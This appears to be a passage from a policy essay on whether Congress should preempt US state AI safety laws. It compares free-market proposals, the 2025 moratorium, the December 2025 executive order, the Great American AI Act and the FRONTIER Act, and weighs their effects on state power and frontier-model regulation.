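An AI developer can't escape a state's laws by moving as easily as a family can. A company that moves from California to Texas still has to follow California's rules if it wants customers in California. It could give up those customers, which would be expensive but possible, whereas escaping a federal law would mean giving up the American market.

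Crews's plan may also run into a constitutional problem. Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate, but must also create a federal scheme that regulates private conduct. The 1978 law on airline fares offers a model, because the Court reads it as giving airlines a federal right to set their own prices. Congress could similarly give developers a right to build AI models free of state rules.

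Crews's plan would give developers a right to build models that pose catastrophic risks, with little except lawsuits to restrain them. Its advantage over most rival plans is that if Congress had barred federal agencies from regulating AI, the Commerce Department could not have cut off Anthropic's models in June 2026. People who feared that hackers would exploit those models would see that as a serious drawback.

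### From the 2024 draft bill to the 99–1 vote

While California was debating SB 1047 in 2024, Dean Ball, Brian Chau and the lawyer Van Lindberg published an early free-market proposal for preemption. Their draft federal bill would have overridden only state laws that, in their view, amounted to bans on open AI research and publishing. "We should make laws like SB 1047 illegal, at least at the State level," Chau wrote on From the New World.

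The bill left states free to punish fraud and deepfakes and to regulate AI within industries such as medicine. Chau explained this as a tactical choice, since established industries liked the existing rules and would oppose any attempt to override them. If someone misused a model to hurt another person, courts would presume the user was responsible unless the user could show that the model had failed.

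That presumption, like R Street's preference for punishing only the people who misuse AI, works for fraud but not for terrorism. A terrorist also has no interest in proving that the developer was at fault. Ball's thinking about the states also changed, and a year later he proposed that state legislatures license the private bodies that would check developers' safety.

The 2025 moratorium went much further. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the House version would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law that specifically targeted AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. General laws, such as those against fraud, would still have applied. The ban would have covered safety rules for frontier models, but also measures unrelated to catastrophe. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* gives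 the example of Tennessee's law against cloning musicians' voices.

Because the moratorium was part of a budget bill, it needed a direct effect on the budget to pass the Senate with a simple majority. Senator Ted Cruz therefore rewrote it so that states could have $500 million of federal money only if they did not regulate AI. Pye called this blatant coercion. He recalled that in 2016 Cruz had accused President Obama of using grants to "blackmail" states into adopting the Common Core school standards.

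The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove the moratorium. Loesel (2025), in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*, written for the free-market James Madison Institute, concluded that a separate bill had no chance of passing. Digital Liberty's *The Senate misses its moment on AI* disagreed, pointing out that even Cruz had voted to remove the moratorium so that the larger bill could pass.

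Digital Liberty was right that the count exaggerated the opposition, but the moratorium would probably have lost anyway. The four Republicans on the Texas Tribune's list and all 47 Democrats would have made 51 votes against it. Under Cruz's version, a state could have kept its frontier safety laws by giving up the money. If the House version had become law and survived in court, states could not have enforced such laws until 2035, so none would have been in force when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

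### What a president can do without Congress

The December 2025 order pursues much the same aim without a statute. It relies on lawsuits, grants and federal agencies because, under the Constitution, only federal statutes, treaties and regulations that Congress has authorised can override state law.

Opponents could argue in court that a state AI law burdens interstate commerce. Thierer says such laws may be unconstitutional if that burden substantially outweighs their local benefits. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A law that makes developers publish safety plans looks easier to defend than the pork ban.

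The agencies have moved slowly. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides some state AI laws, including Colorado's law on biased decisions. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over that law, but the state replaced it in May before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

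Political pressure has sometimes been enough to stop a state bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Republican legislator's frontier AI bill died in Utah's senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. But ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states overall were regulating AI more six months after the order than before it.

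A libertarian who supports preemption should be uneasy about this method even where it works, because the administration chooses which state laws to challenge and which states risk losing money, without a statute that sets the terms. Crews accepts the condition on broadband grants as a stopgap, but would rather abolish the grants than let the federal government use them to coerce states.

### Development for Washington, use for the states

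In a four-page framework sent to Congress in March 2026, the White House asked for broad preemption of state laws and no new regulator. The James Madison Institute described the framework as essentially the blueprint that free-market technology advocates had wanted for years. The Great American AI Act, which followed in June, would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but it would also have put federal safety frameworks, audits and incident reports in their place.

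The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would have kept control of how people distribute and use AI, and their general laws would have stayed in force. Thierer had recommended a similar division in his testimony. This division fits Brandeis's condition fairly well, since training decisions affect everyone who uses a model, while a hospital's use of it mostly affects that hospital's patients.

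The boundary is harder to draw in practice. *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that all the core safety work happens during development. Bullock expects courts to judge a state law by what it does rather than how it is worded. In another California pork case, the Supreme Court struck down a sales ban because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to do. Bullock therefore thinks the draft would probably override any state law that companies could realistically obey only by changing how they develop models.

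Suppose a state forbids companies from offering its residents a model that explains how to make nerve gas. A company that runs the model on its own computers might comply by filtering the answers, so the law could survive as a rule about use. But if a company publishes its model for download, users can remove the filter, so the company would have to change the training. A court might then strike down the law as it applied to that company, and the state would lose its power over the models that are hardest to control after release.

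The proposals differ in how much they take from the states:

| Proposal | What states could not do | What states could still do | Federal rule in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Chau and Lindberg, 2024 | In effect ban open AI research and publishing | Regulate misuse and particular industries | Presumption that users are responsible |
| House moratorium, 2025 | Enforce AI-specific laws for ten years | Enforce general laws | None |
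| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Specifically regulate model development for three years | Regulate use and enforce general laws | Frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add developer duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports | Regulate use, protect minors and enforce general laws | Similar duties, plus power to suspend a model |

The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June draft, but it has a gap that should trouble people who want uniform rules. Rep. Lori Trahan's summary lists only transparency, audits and incident reports as subjects that states may not regulate. The list does not include state licences for frontier models or powers to shut them down. Unless courts found that such laws conflicted with the federal one, the Act would block the states' lightest rules but leave them free to write much heavier ones.

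State attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe a similar compromise over food labels around 1990, when Congress let states enforce a tough national standard but not change it. State enforcement would give libertarians who value dispersed power part of what they want, since a president who ignored violations by a friendly company could not stop a state from suing it. But it would also let an ambitious state prosecutor pursue a company that federal officials thought had done nothing wrong.

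### Cato's advice to the new Congress

By December 2026 Congress had still not passed a preemption law, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January. In a new summary of the FRONTIER Act published on November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place.

A federal floor is close to what Weinberg asked for, but it would give Thierer's side almost nothing. Developers would have to follow the federal law and could still face a stricter one in California. It would also limit the states' role as laboratories, because they could experiment only with rules stricter than the federal minimum. Montana, for example, which has passed a "right to compute" law to protect people's freedom to use computing, could not try a lighter rule for frontier developers.

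The Cato Institute wants a single national law that overrides state AI laws, as it said in October in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), its assessment of a frontier AI framework from Senator Maria Cantwell. After the election, Londoño argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that divided government could produce a modest law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation, because many new members want strict AI rules but a bill must also survive the veto of a president who prefers light ones.

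He can take some encouragement from history. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress usually overrides state laws when supporters of regulation can strike a deal with an industry that fears many state rules more than one federal rule. The best time seems to be after state laws have begun to multiply but before they are entrenched, which describes frontier AI in late 2026 fairly well.

But a veto can only block a bill. If no bill passes, the existing state laws stay in force and states can add to them, so Democrats who like those laws have little reason to give up the floor. Libertarians who fear federal power more than California's could accept that outcome. Those who want a national market would have to offer Democrats strong enough federal rules in exchange for the floor, and Crews would probably think that too much to concede.
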